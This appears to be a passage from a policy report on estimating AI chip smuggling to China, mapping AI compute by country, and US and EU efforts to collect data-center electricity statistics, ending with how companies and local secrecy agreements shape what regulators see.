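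Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April, covers a longer period and counts computing power instead of chips. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute. Epoch AI blended two calculations:

- **Diversion.** Epoch AI listed alleged cases from indictments and news reports, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up the result for cases nobody had detected. The median was about 530,000.
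- **Resale.** Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each handles in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass such sellers. The median was about 700,000.

Two cases account for most of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted, with about 141,000 from the Supermicro indictment and about 111,000 from Megaspeed. In the indictment, prosecutors valued the servers sold to the intermediary at $2.5 billion but specifically described only $510 million worth as reaching China. Epoch AI gave both cases wide ranges, and the range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

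Estimates of smuggling depend even more on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists find. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. The true total is 1.3 million if the detection rate is 10%, 520,000 if it is 25%, and about 160,000 if it is 80%. Epoch AI's median estimate of 25% draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

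Other estimates add only limited confirmation because some of them rely on the CNAS study. Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and their sales largely from that study, and the newsletter ChinaTalk also started from it to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, assumed that smugglers would take 4% of American chipmakers' planned 2026 output, or 276,000 chips. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) presented that assumption as also following from the CNAS figure.

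Researchers cannot find smuggled chips by subtracting known owners' chips from total sales, because the margin of error is too large. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The mistake was larger than its median estimate of all chips smuggled to China.

### Checking the estimates against trade records

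Epoch AI's Megaspeed figure comes from a Bloomberg comparison. Trade records showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged servers and racks holding about 86,000. The leading independent estimate of smuggling therefore relies partly on Nvidia's own inspection count.

Some of the missing 50,000 chips may have arrived after Nvidia's count rather than gone to China. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At Megaspeed's average import price of about $34,000 per chip, that would be roughly 23,000 chips, or nearly half the gap, if they all arrived between Nvidia's count and November. Officials could narrow this down by comparing inspection dates with shipment dates.

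The Information made the larger allegation that a network linked to Megaspeed and its subsidiary Speedmatrix had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips to China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* noted that Reuters could not verify this. Even if every chip Megaspeed imported had gone to China, more than 100,000 of the 240,000 would have had to come through other companies.

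Customs records from China and Malaysia provide a check that does not rely on Nvidia's figures. A September 2026 analysis summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have reason to hide controlled chips when leaving Malaysia, but importers in China have little reason to, because selling the chips is legal there. At $34,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 94,000 chips.

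That is probably too high, since some of the servers may have had no AI chips. Countries also record trade differently, so a Malaysian-made server that travels through Singapore may appear as a Malaysian product in China's statistics and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. Still, the gap supports the view that smugglers moved tens of thousands of chips, and it covers only one route.

The documented cases are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a US research organization that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese university purchases between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS said its findings almost certainly understated the total. Malaysian customs seized just over $25 million worth of goods in at least five cases linked to one network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12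 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The seized goods were worth less than 1% of the trade gap.

### Chips sold to Chinese companies abroad

Smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide AI chip exports. Critics argued that this let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a license. On May 31, 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in guidance that sales to such subsidiaries had required a license since 2023.

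The only public estimate of sales in the intervening year is weak. It comes from an unnamed person in the chip industry, who put the number in the hundreds of thousands but gave no method or range, according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had bought the chips "very likely at scale," but he also gave no number.

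An Nvidia official said the guidance changed nothing for the company, because a letter from the Commerce Department had already barred it from shipping the chips without a license. This does not necessarily contradict the industry source, since server makers may not have received such a letter and may have read the rules differently. AMD did not immediately comment. BIS could test both claims by asking Nvidia, AMD and the main server makers for their sales to these subsidiaries. License records would not help, because a seller who believed it needed no license would not have applied for one.

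A count of sales would also miss rented chips. Apex rented capacity from Megaspeed, and its two large entries work out to about $3.45 million per system, roughly the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If each system was such a rack, the order for 440 systems was for capacity on about 32,000 chips, none of which Apex would have bought. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-center capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to an S&P Global study reported by The Korea Times. But some of that capacity may be empty or used for ordinary servers.

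Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. This and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate imply that Chinese companies rent about 400,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents abroad. The calculation is rough because the two estimates have different dates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that the US government needs something like a know-your-customer scheme to find out how China uses compute, and expressed hope that the government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

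### Which countries host AI compute

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, researchers at the University of Oxford and the Australian National University, was one of the first attempts to map AI compute by country. They used the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, to list the companies' cloud regions as of October 2023. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centers that customers can choose as the location for their work. The researchers found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of the regions offered Nvidia GPUs that they considered relevant to AI.

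A census of cloud regions counted 27 with GPUs in China and 22 in the United States. Eight of the nine regions offering the H100, the best chip of the time, were in the United States, while most of China's relied on the V100, a chip from 2017. An official who used the number of regions to measure computing power would have put China ahead despite this difference in chips. The census also left out Google's TPUs and private clusters, such as those Meta uses for its own models.

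Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledged that they had counted cloud regions, not chips. They interviewed ten experts, three from hyperscalers, and none would or could give the number of GPUs in a region, which cloud companies treat as highly confidential. The census therefore relies almost entirely on what the companies chose to tell potential customers. Those lists are probably accurate, since a customer who could not rent an advertised chip would complain. But the lists are old, and Malaysia, which had one region with GPUs in 2023, has since become a major importer of AI chips.

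Two later methods give a better estimate of each country's computing power. In Epoch AI's dataset of individual GPU clusters, the basis of *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States had about 75% of total performance in 2025 and China had 15%. Epoch's newer estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, is that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The American share is probably about right, since two quite different sets of data give nearly the same figure.

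China's share is much less certain. Federal Reserve staff treated the cluster data for China as a lower bound because of limited coverage and the secrecy around Chinese computing. Customs records can miss smuggled chips. Chinese chip production is also hard to count. TSMC made more than three million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) for Chinese companies' AI projects, sometimes in violation of US rules, according to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*.

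### Counting chips from electricity use

A power meter can tell officials something about a data center without relying on the chipmaker's records. The number of chips at a site is approximately:

site power ÷ (overhead × server power per chip × load)

Overhead is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers, and most of the rest goes to cooling. Load is the share of their rated power that the servers are using. A site that draws 50 megawatts with an overhead of 1.3, for example, has about 38.5 megawatts for its computers. Nvidia rates its eight-chip B200 server at 14.3 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, and its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

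| Chip | Number at full rated power | Number at 60% of rated power |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 30,200 | 50,300 |
| B200 | 21,500 | 35,900 |

The same meter reading could therefore come from 21,500 chips or 50,300. Their computing power could be anywhere from about 30,000 H100-equivalents (H100s at full power) to about 81,500 (B200s at 60%). Tom's Hardware made the same objection to Malaysia's plan to compare operators' chip imports with their electricity use.

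Knowing the chip model reduces the uncertainty but may not reveal smuggling. If an operator has declared 21,500 B200s and its site draws only 30 megawatts, all the chips may be present and running at 60% of full power, or 8,600 may be gone and the rest running at full power. Officials could ask the operator to run every server at full load for an hour and see whether the site reaches 50 megawatts. An operator with missing chips would fail this test unless it connected other equipment to make up the difference.

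Electricity use is better evidence against exaggeration. Running 100,000 B200s at full power takes more than 200 megawatts, so a company that claimed to be doing so on a 50-megawatt site would be wrong. But export officials are usually looking for missing chips, and low electricity use can only help them choose which sites to visit.

### Which errors need a lie

Most of the figures that misled people did so because of how they were defined. Nvidia's Singapore revenue, Malaysia's 117 projects, the 880,000 approved chips and Megaspeed's $13.3 billion in deals may all be correct, even though people misread them. Nvidia had some choice about which definition to use, and it switched to one that removed the Singapore figure while that figure was attracting attention. Its stated reason is plausible, though, since most of the revenue billed to Singapore came from companies with headquarters elsewhere.

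The public doesn't know how many smuggling cases have gone undetected, how many chips have been sold to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, or how many GPUs are in each cloud region. Cloud companies could publish their regional GPU counts immediately, and sellers could at least count their direct sales to the subsidiaries, but nobody can look up the number of undetected smuggling cases.

False statements are the main explanation for chips that disappear after a sale. Malaysian customs officers said that servers they seized in October 2026 had been falsely declared as ordinary electronic goods. The same month, American prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a computer supplier, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China using false end-user documents. Outlook India reports that Singapore police have charged four people and four companies with fraud over claims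 that Singaporean firms would be the end users of servers from suppliers including Dell and Supermicro. The charges remain unproven. In all these cases the alleged lies came from buyers or shippers, and some of the alleged victims were the sellers whose records officials rely on.

The table shows which figures have held up when researchers or officials compared them with another source.

| Figure | Comparison | Result |
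|---|---|---|
| Less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue shipped to Singapore | Singapore's minister said less than 1% | Consistent, if his data were separate |
| United States has about 75% of AI compute | Customs-based estimate of 72% | Consistent |
| China has about 15% of AI compute | Customs-based estimate of about 10% | Uncertain |
| Nvidia cataloged 86,000 chips at Megaspeed | Imports of at least 136,000 | Unexplained gap |
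| Malaysia exported $0.6 billion of servers to China | China recorded $3.8 billion | Conflicting |
| Hundreds of thousands of chips sold to Chinese subsidiaries abroad | None published | Untested |

Nvidia's total revenue is also fairly reliable, because outside auditors check its annual accounts. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales and ownership start from that revenue. Epoch AI also makes separate estimates from the supply of wafers, packaging and memory, and these use Nvidia's and AMD's balance sheets to work out how much stock each company holds. Auditors can confirm that Nvidia was paid for a chip, but they have no reason to check which country the chip is in.

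## Statistics on data-center electricity use

Utilities meter the power they sell to data centers, and operators receive the bills, so both have records of a data center's electricity use. Officials could compare the two sets of records, but no US agency has collected them for data centers nationwide. The federal government instead relies on researchers' models, which depend partly on shipment figures that originate with chip and server makers. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, proposed an annual survey to replace those estimates with figures from individual sites.

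### How researchers estimate the national total

The most widely cited US estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the Energy Department funds. The laboratory calculated that data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. The figure leaves out cryptocurrency mining.

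The laboratory's researchers did not add up meter readings. They took server shipments from market-research firms, estimated how many of the machines were still in service, and multiplied by the power each type was likely to use. They did the same for storage and networking equipment and then added an allowance for cooling. For one type of server, the calculation is roughly:

electricity per year = servers in use × rated power × load × 8,760 hours × overhead

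Load is again the share of rated power in use, and overhead mainly covers cooling. The table applies the formula under three sets of assumptions to Nvidia's eight-chip B200 server, which has a rated power of 14.3 kilowatts.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers in use | 80,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Load | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Overhead | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Electricity per year | 6.0 TWh | 10.6 TWh | 16.8 TWh |

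None of these assumptions is unreasonable, but the high estimate is nearly three times the low one. In practice, some errors cancel out. Researchers also know more about ordinary servers than about AI servers, which are newer.

The method also limits how well officials can use the national electricity estimate to check Nvidia's sales. The estimate depends on shipment figures that market-research firms build largely from manufacturers' accounts and interviews with people in the industry, so the check would rely partly on Nvidia's own figures.

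Even estimates of past use can change a good deal. In 2016 the laboratory estimated that data centers had used about 70 TWh in 2014. By 2024, after changing its methods, it had lowered that estimate to 58 TWh.

### Why forecasts differ so much

The Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024) gives Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's projection that data centers' electricity use will double or triple by 2028, to between 325 and 580 TWh, or 6.7% to 12% of US electricity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) cites this projected share in arguing for compulsory reporting.

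The two ends of that range differ by 255 TWh. Under the table's middle assumptions, one B200 uses about 13,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so the gap equals the annual electricity use of about 19 million B200s. Those chips would have more than twice the computing power that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world at the end of 2025.

Forecasts of data-center electricity use differ mostly because of their assumptions about how many AI chips manufacturers will ship, how hard operators will run them and how much power cooling will need. Chip shipments depend on factories in Taiwan and on the spending plans of a few American companies. Developers also often ask several utilities to supply the same project while they compare offers, so a planner who adds up all the requests will count some data centers two or three times. Discounting the requests too heavily may lead planners to build too few power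 lines.

Forecasts of data-center electricity use have been badly wrong before. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that data centers could use more than 100 TWh a year by 2011. Operators then moved much of their work to larger, more efficient sites, and use in 2014 was well below 100 TWh on either of the laboratory's estimates. The forecast was reasonable for its time, but nobody was collecting the annual data that would have shown the change early.

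Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argues that uncertainty about data-center electricity use forces grid operators into cautious, expensive plans that consumers pay for. It also found that estimates of the electricity used by a single chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. Companies could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing measurements.

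### Counting buildings instead of servers

A Harvard-led team used a method that does not need shipment figures. It located 403 hyperscale data centers and used the size of their buildings to estimate power capacity and then electricity use. The result was about 82 TWh a year, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. TechRadar's *So much for green AI* gives the range as 68 to 99 TWh for the year to April 2025.

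This does not contradict the laboratory's 176 TWh, since the Harvard team counted only the largest type of site and left out data centers that run on their own off-grid gas plants. A weakness of the method is that a building's footprint is a poor guide to whether its halls are full.

Electricity sales in Virginia provide a partial check on the study. Its 142 sites there used the equivalent of about 15% of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, the largest seller, estimated that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The percentages have different denominators and cover different periods, and Dominion's customers include smaller data centers that the study left out. Dominion still has the better evidence because it bills these customers.

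The US Energy Information Administration runs ten surveys of the companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity (EIA, 2025). The surveys that cover sales generally divide customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation users, so a cloud company's data centers can be counted in the same category as shops and offices.

### EIA and the oil companies' figures

EIA exists because the U.S. government once depended on the oil industry for facts about oil. When Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States in October 1973, the government had few independent figures on the country's oil stocks and relied heavily on the companies and their trade group, the American Petroleum Institute. As drivers waited in line for gasoline, many members of Congress suspected the companies of exaggerating the shortage to raise prices, and officials could not easily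 confirm or refute this.

Congress gave the government power to demand energy data in the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974. Congress created a statistical office in 1976 and replaced it with the Energy Information Administration (EIA) the following year, when it set up the Department of Energy. EIA's administrator can publish data and analysis without the approval of any other official.

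Even with compulsory reporting, the government still depends on oil companies to fill in the forms. But EIA now collects data from refiners, pipelines, importers and storage terminals, so one company's deliveries should appear among another's receipts. EIA publishes the mismatch in its weekly oil statistics as an "adjustment," which covers crude oil unaccounted for in the other figures. No agency publishes a comparable figure for AI chips, although BIS could calculate one if Nvidia, the server makers and the cloud companies all had to report.

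The American Petroleum Institute still runs a voluntary weekly survey of oil stocks and usually releases the results a day before EIA publishes its own. Traders watch both but generally treat EIA's figures as definitive.

### The cryptocurrency survey of 2024

EIA's first attempt to measure a computing industry with a compulsory survey failed within weeks. Cryptocurrency miners run warehouses of specialized computers, and EIA estimated in early 2024 that they used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity. In January 2024 the White House budget office gave EIA emergency clearance to survey commercial miners without the public comment period that the Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires.

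According to CNA's *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*, miners sued in Texas, claiming that the survey was rushed and invasive. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey in February. EIA settled the following week, agreeing to destroy the answers it had already received and to seek public comment before trying again.

The case mainly concerned EIA's use of the emergency procedure. No court ruled that EIA lacked the power to ask miners how much electricity they used. BIS had also used emergency clearance for its chip questionnaire in 2021, but that survey was voluntary, so companies that objected could leave answers out.

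### The voluntary pilots of 2026

EIA moved more slowly with data centers. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, called the sector one "that we don't have a lot of visibility into," according to CNA. On March 25, 2026, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies, with web surveys in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies in these areas and asked each to report on at least one data center.

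In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that April, EIA (2026) said the pilots' topics included annual electricity use, power generated on site, the type and size of the data center, its cooling system, "server metrics" and power usage effectiveness, the industry's measure of overhead. Each company received only some of the questions. EIA wanted answers by May and planned a second round in at least three more states, with both rounds complete by September 30. The clearance it was using required the pilots to be voluntary, and Abbey wrote that the results would not count as official statistics.

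EIA asked 50 data centers to take part in an earlier pilot, which it reported on in 2021, and nine responded, according to the May edition of the Congressional Research Service (2026) report. At the same 18% rate, about 35 of the 196 companies would have answered in 2026. The actual number may be higher because interest in the subject has grown so much since 2021, but the 2026 response rate is not public. In late November, Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results.

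The main purpose of the pilots was to learn which questions operators could understand and answer, and a dozen careful interviews may be enough for that. If few operators responded, though, the results would be a poor basis for national estimates, because operators with efficient sites have more reason to volunteer.

Texas obtained far more answers through an audit of data centers ordered by Governor Greg Abbott. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, sent developers more than 250 questions. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects responded. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, and by December 3 the developers of only six had said they were willing.

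The developers had strong reasons to answer ERCOT, because a large project needs its cooperation to connect to the grid and lawmakers were already filing bills to restrict data centers. They had little to gain from publication. ERCOT thought some were worried about revealing exact locations, so it offered to replace the GPS coordinates with the county name, but it refused to let developers choose which other answers to release. The two response rates suggest that companies will tell officials a great deal in confidence when they need something from them, but that little of it will become public if each company can veto publication.

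### The survey proposed in November 2026

The proposed Form EIA-872 would go to every US data center with computing equipment designed for at least 1 megawatt. It would cover dedicated buildings, campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, and separate data-center areas within larger buildings, according to yam News' *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The threshold is low enough to include small AI clusters, since one megawatt can run about 98 of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers, or 784 chips, at full rated power.

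EIA expects 1,400 data centers to file once a year, starting in 2027 with data for 2026. It estimates that this will take them 12,200 hours and cost about $1.16 million in total, or 8.7 hours and roughly $830 per site. One AI chip costs more than that, so operators will struggle to argue that the form is too expensive. Voltgrid News found that the notice does not list the questions, although it mentions energy consumption and related "physical and operational characteristics." The pilots are the best guide to what EIA will ask.

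Voltgrid News also noted that the notice does not state whether filing would be compulsory. EIA's April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren described a plan for a compulsory survey after the pilots, and EIA probably has the authority to require one. A March 2026 letter to the agency, published by Warren's office, cites the 1974 act, which lets the government require consumption data from facilities that use large amounts of energy. EIA can seek civil penalties of a little over $10,000 a day in its existing compulsory surveys. At that rate, an operator that refused for a full year would risk around $4 million, which a hyperscaler could easily afford.

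The answers would fall under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, so EIA could use them only for statistics and publish only aggregate figures. An EIA employee who willfully disclosed a named company's answers could go to prison for up to five years. EIA could not give BIS a data center's form, even if BIS suspected that the site had reported chips it did not have.

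This protection gives companies less reason to distort their answers, because they know regulators cannot see them. But where one company owns most of the data centers in an area, a published total would reveal that company's use, so EIA would probably have to withhold the total. The resulting gaps could make local and regional planning harder in the places where a single operator has the greatest effect on the grid.

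EIA is taking comments on the form until January 26, 2027. It must then send the form to the White House budget office, which takes another round of comments before it decides. EIA (2026) has also proposed an annual survey of factories' energy use to supplement the one it runs every four years. Rigzone's *EIA Launches Pilot Studies to Assess Data Center Energy Demand* quotes Abbey as saying of the older surveys that "they were conceived decades ago." A four-year cycle would be too slow for AI data centers, since Nvidia has gone from the H100 to Blackwell and beyond in about that time.

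### A new duty for utilities

Congress has meanwhile directed EIA to change Form 861, its annual survey of utilities, to cover computing sites, yam News reported. The requirement is part of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which mostly concerns permits for energy projects and who pays for power lines. The Senate passed the act on November 19, 2026, by 62 votes to 33, according to IBTimes UK's *US Energy Bill Promises 'Cheaper, Cleaner Energy', Says Senator*. The House followed on December 1, by 249 to 176, and President Trump signed it two days later, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners*.

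Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes the reporting section of the bill as senators introduced it in September. The section covered customers whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or storage equipment, including equipment for AI, cloud services and cryptocurrency. It did not cover a factory with a server room. Congress changed other parts of the bill before passing it, so the final definition may differ.

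Form 861 should be harder for operators to influence than Form EIA-872, because utilities fill in Form 861 from their billing records and have no obvious reason to understate sales. But a utility may not know what a customer does inside a rented warehouse, and its records don't include electricity that a data center generates for itself. Data centers that run on off-grid gas plants would be missing altogether.

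The two forms would be most useful together. If operators reported using 250 TWh in a year and utilities reported selling them 210 TWh, on-site generation should account for the 40 TWh difference. EIA could check this against the operators' answers about their generators. If the generators produced only 15 TWh, either some utilities had classified data centers as something else or some operators had overstated their use. EIA already makes this kind of comparison with oil.

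Grid regulators are also building lists of the largest electricity users. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a requirement that utilities in PJM, the grid region covering much of the eastern United States, report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a register, yam News reported.

Some members of Congress want more of this information to be public. Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act would make EIA collect and publish details of existing and proposed data centers, including who owns them and how much energy and water they use. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, reports that companies could be fined up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. That is about 100 times EIA's usual penalty. Another bill, from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer, would require AI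 data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental effects each year to the Environmental Protection Agency. A 2024 bill would have made such reporting voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Neither Vindman's bill nor the Barragán and Beyer bill had become law by early December.

### The European Union's database

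The European Union was first to require data centers to report. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, half of EIA's proposed minimum, and exempts those that serve only defense or civil protection. Operators had to submit their first reports to a European database by September 2024, and the deadline is now May 15 each year. They report energy and water use, waste heat, renewable energy and some measures of computing capacity, but not how many AI chips of each model they have.

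Only a little over a third of the data centers thought to be covered took part in the first round, even though reporting was compulsory. The directive leaves penalties to national governments, which had until October 2025 to write it into their own laws, so an operator that ignored the first deadline often faced little risk of a penalty.

The directive required governments to make operators publish their data, apart from trade secrets and other legally protected information. But the European Commission's detailed rules of 2024 classed all figures for individual data centers as confidential, on the ground that they affect operators' commercial interests. The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole.

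Operators and their trade groups had asked for confidentiality when the Commission consulted on its draft. The clause gave them more protection than the directive's exception, which might have required a company to show that a particular number was a trade secret. This is consistent with industry influence but does not prove it, because officials may also have hoped that secrecy would encourage companies to report. If so, the first round was disappointing. Texas also promised confidentiality at first and got answers from nearly every company, so the more important difference was probably ERCOT's power over the companies it asked.

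| Scheme | Who reports | Status in early December 2026 | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 | Data centers of 1 MW or more | Open for comment | Aggregate statistics |
| Revised Form 861 | Utilities | Law signed, changes still to come | Not yet settled |
| Texas audit | Developers of more than 400 projects | Nearly complete | A summary, and individual answers from those who agree |
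| Data Center Oversight Act | Data-center operators | Bill | Details of existing and proposed data centers |
| EU database | Data centers of 500 kW or more | In force | Totals and averages |

### What electricity use reveals about AI chips

National electricity data could show whether companies are switching on AI chips at roughly the rate they claim to buy them. Under the middle assumptions in the first table, a million new B200s would add about 13 TWh a year. If chipmakers reported selling several million chips to American customers and data centers' electricity use barely rose, officials would have reason to ask whether the chips were idle, undelivered or somewhere else. Unlike the current estimates, a survey based on meter readings would not rely on chipmakers' shipment figures.

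Smaller discrepancies would not show up in electricity statistics. If Nvidia overstated its American shipments by 50,000 chips to raise its cap on H200 sales to China, the missing machines would have used about 0.5 TWh a year, or 0.3% of data centers' electricity use in 2023. Ordinary changes in the weather could hide a difference that small by changing how much electricity cooling uses. Export officials would have to check delivery records to find the overstatement.

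Total data-center electricity use includes ordinary servers running search engines, databases and video services as well as AI. Form EIA-872 could separate out AI if it included a question about the electricity used by servers with AI chips. Even then, an annual figure could not distinguish training from answering users' requests. The power-based classifiers that researchers have tested depend on patterns lasting a few seconds, which disappear in an annual total. An electricity bill also does not show which customer rented the machines.

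EIA could ask operators how many AI chips of each model they have installed. Its pilots included server metrics, so this would be a small change. About 1,400 responses would give the government a national count that did not come from Nvidia, and EIA could publish the total under the confidentiality law. The main difficulty would be colocation operators, who often do not know which chips their tenants have installed, so EIA would have to ask the tenants too.

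## How companies shape what officials see

If EIA asks data centers how many AI chips they have installed, operators will have helped shape the question through the pilots and their comments on the form. Such consultation is normal and usually improves a survey. But companies can also affect what officials know in ways that serve them better than the public, often without saying anything false.

### Intermediaries and information capture

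In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal added a third party to older models of regulation, which had only a regulator and the target whose behavior it wants to change. This third party, the intermediary, is any person or organization that works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to influence the target. Besides banks and airlines, Heim and colleagues give the examples of phone and internet companies, which some governments require to keep records of their customers' activities, and cloud companies, which have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

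Regulators use intermediaries because they have access and expertise that officials lack, but intermediaries also have their own goals. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, exporters act as intermediaries by checking foreign data centers for BIS, which also regulates the exporters. An exporter earns money when a data center passes its checks. Banks have a similar conflict of interest, but American banks must report suspicious transactions even when a customer only attempts them, while an exporter that turns away a suspicious buyer does not have to report it.

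In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the American legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that a company can capture an agency by supplying too much information, as well as by the usual means of offering officials money, jobs or friendship. An American agency that proposes a rule has to consider the comments it receives, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important one. A company can therefore submit thousands of technical pages at little risk. Officials have to work through them, smaller groups that cannot afford experts drop out, and the agency ends up negotiating mainly with the company.

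Wagner wrote about excess information, but withholding information has a similar effect, because officials again see what the company selected. A company can also do both. If Nvidia sent BIS one reading a minute from each of the 100,000 chips in Fleet Intelligence, BIS would receive 144 million readings a day, but could not tell from them that a customer had refused to open some boxes.

Showing that a company influenced officials requires evidence that they saw less, or decided differently, because of what it did. This is harder to show than an attempt to influence them, because officials often had other reasons for their decisions.

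### Choosing what to measure and keep

Nvidia decides which customers must use Fleet Intelligence, which covers only a small share of its chips. It also decided to stop publishing revenue by billing address. These decisions determine which chips or sales outsiders can count. Customs records and company registers can replace some of the missing information.

Jensen Huang told the House committees that he had regularly deleted his correspondence on messaging apps, including with President Trump, WXXI News reported. He promised to preserve it in future. His messages from 2025 might have shown when he learned that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, which is important for judging his public statements. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the phrases he heard most often from Huang were "I do not recall" and "I don't know."

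Nobody has shown that Huang deleted messages to keep them from investigators, and many people clear their messages out of habit. Recipients may still have copies, and Nvidia's email and sales records should have survived. After interviewing Nvidia's general counsel, Mast suggested a less sinister explanation for the company's poor records. He said Nvidia "probably had controls like a video game chip making company," according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). A company that sold graphics cards to gamers had little reason to track who ended up with them.

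### Secrecy agreements with local governments

A developer usually has to discuss land, water, power and taxes with a county or town before it builds a data center. Local officials can therefore learn a site's size, its electricity demand and sometimes its future user long before a federal agency does. Many developers first ask these officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which bars them from revealing what they learn.

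The best count of localities with data center nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) comes from Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. Sociologist Eric Bonds and student Viktor Newby requested public records from every locality in the state with a proposed or existing data center and found that 25 of 31 had signed at least one NDA, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. WLRN's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026) gives the figure as 25 of 31 projects, but the requests went to local governments. The count does not show what share of Virginia's data centers the agreements cover, because a locality with ten data centers counts the same whether its agreements cover one of them or all ten.

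Uphaus reports in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that the Virginia nondisclosure agreements often cover a project's size and its energy and water demands, and sometimes the company's name. Pima County, Arizona, signed a more restrictive agreement in 2023. Without Amazon's written consent, the county could not reveal that the two were in talks, except where public-records law required it, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026).

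The agreements can also keep information from other officials. Amazon has invested more than $13 billion in a data-center complex in South Bend, Indiana. Elected officials there said local government employees could not answer their questions about it because the employees had signed NDAs, according to Infobae's *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (2026).

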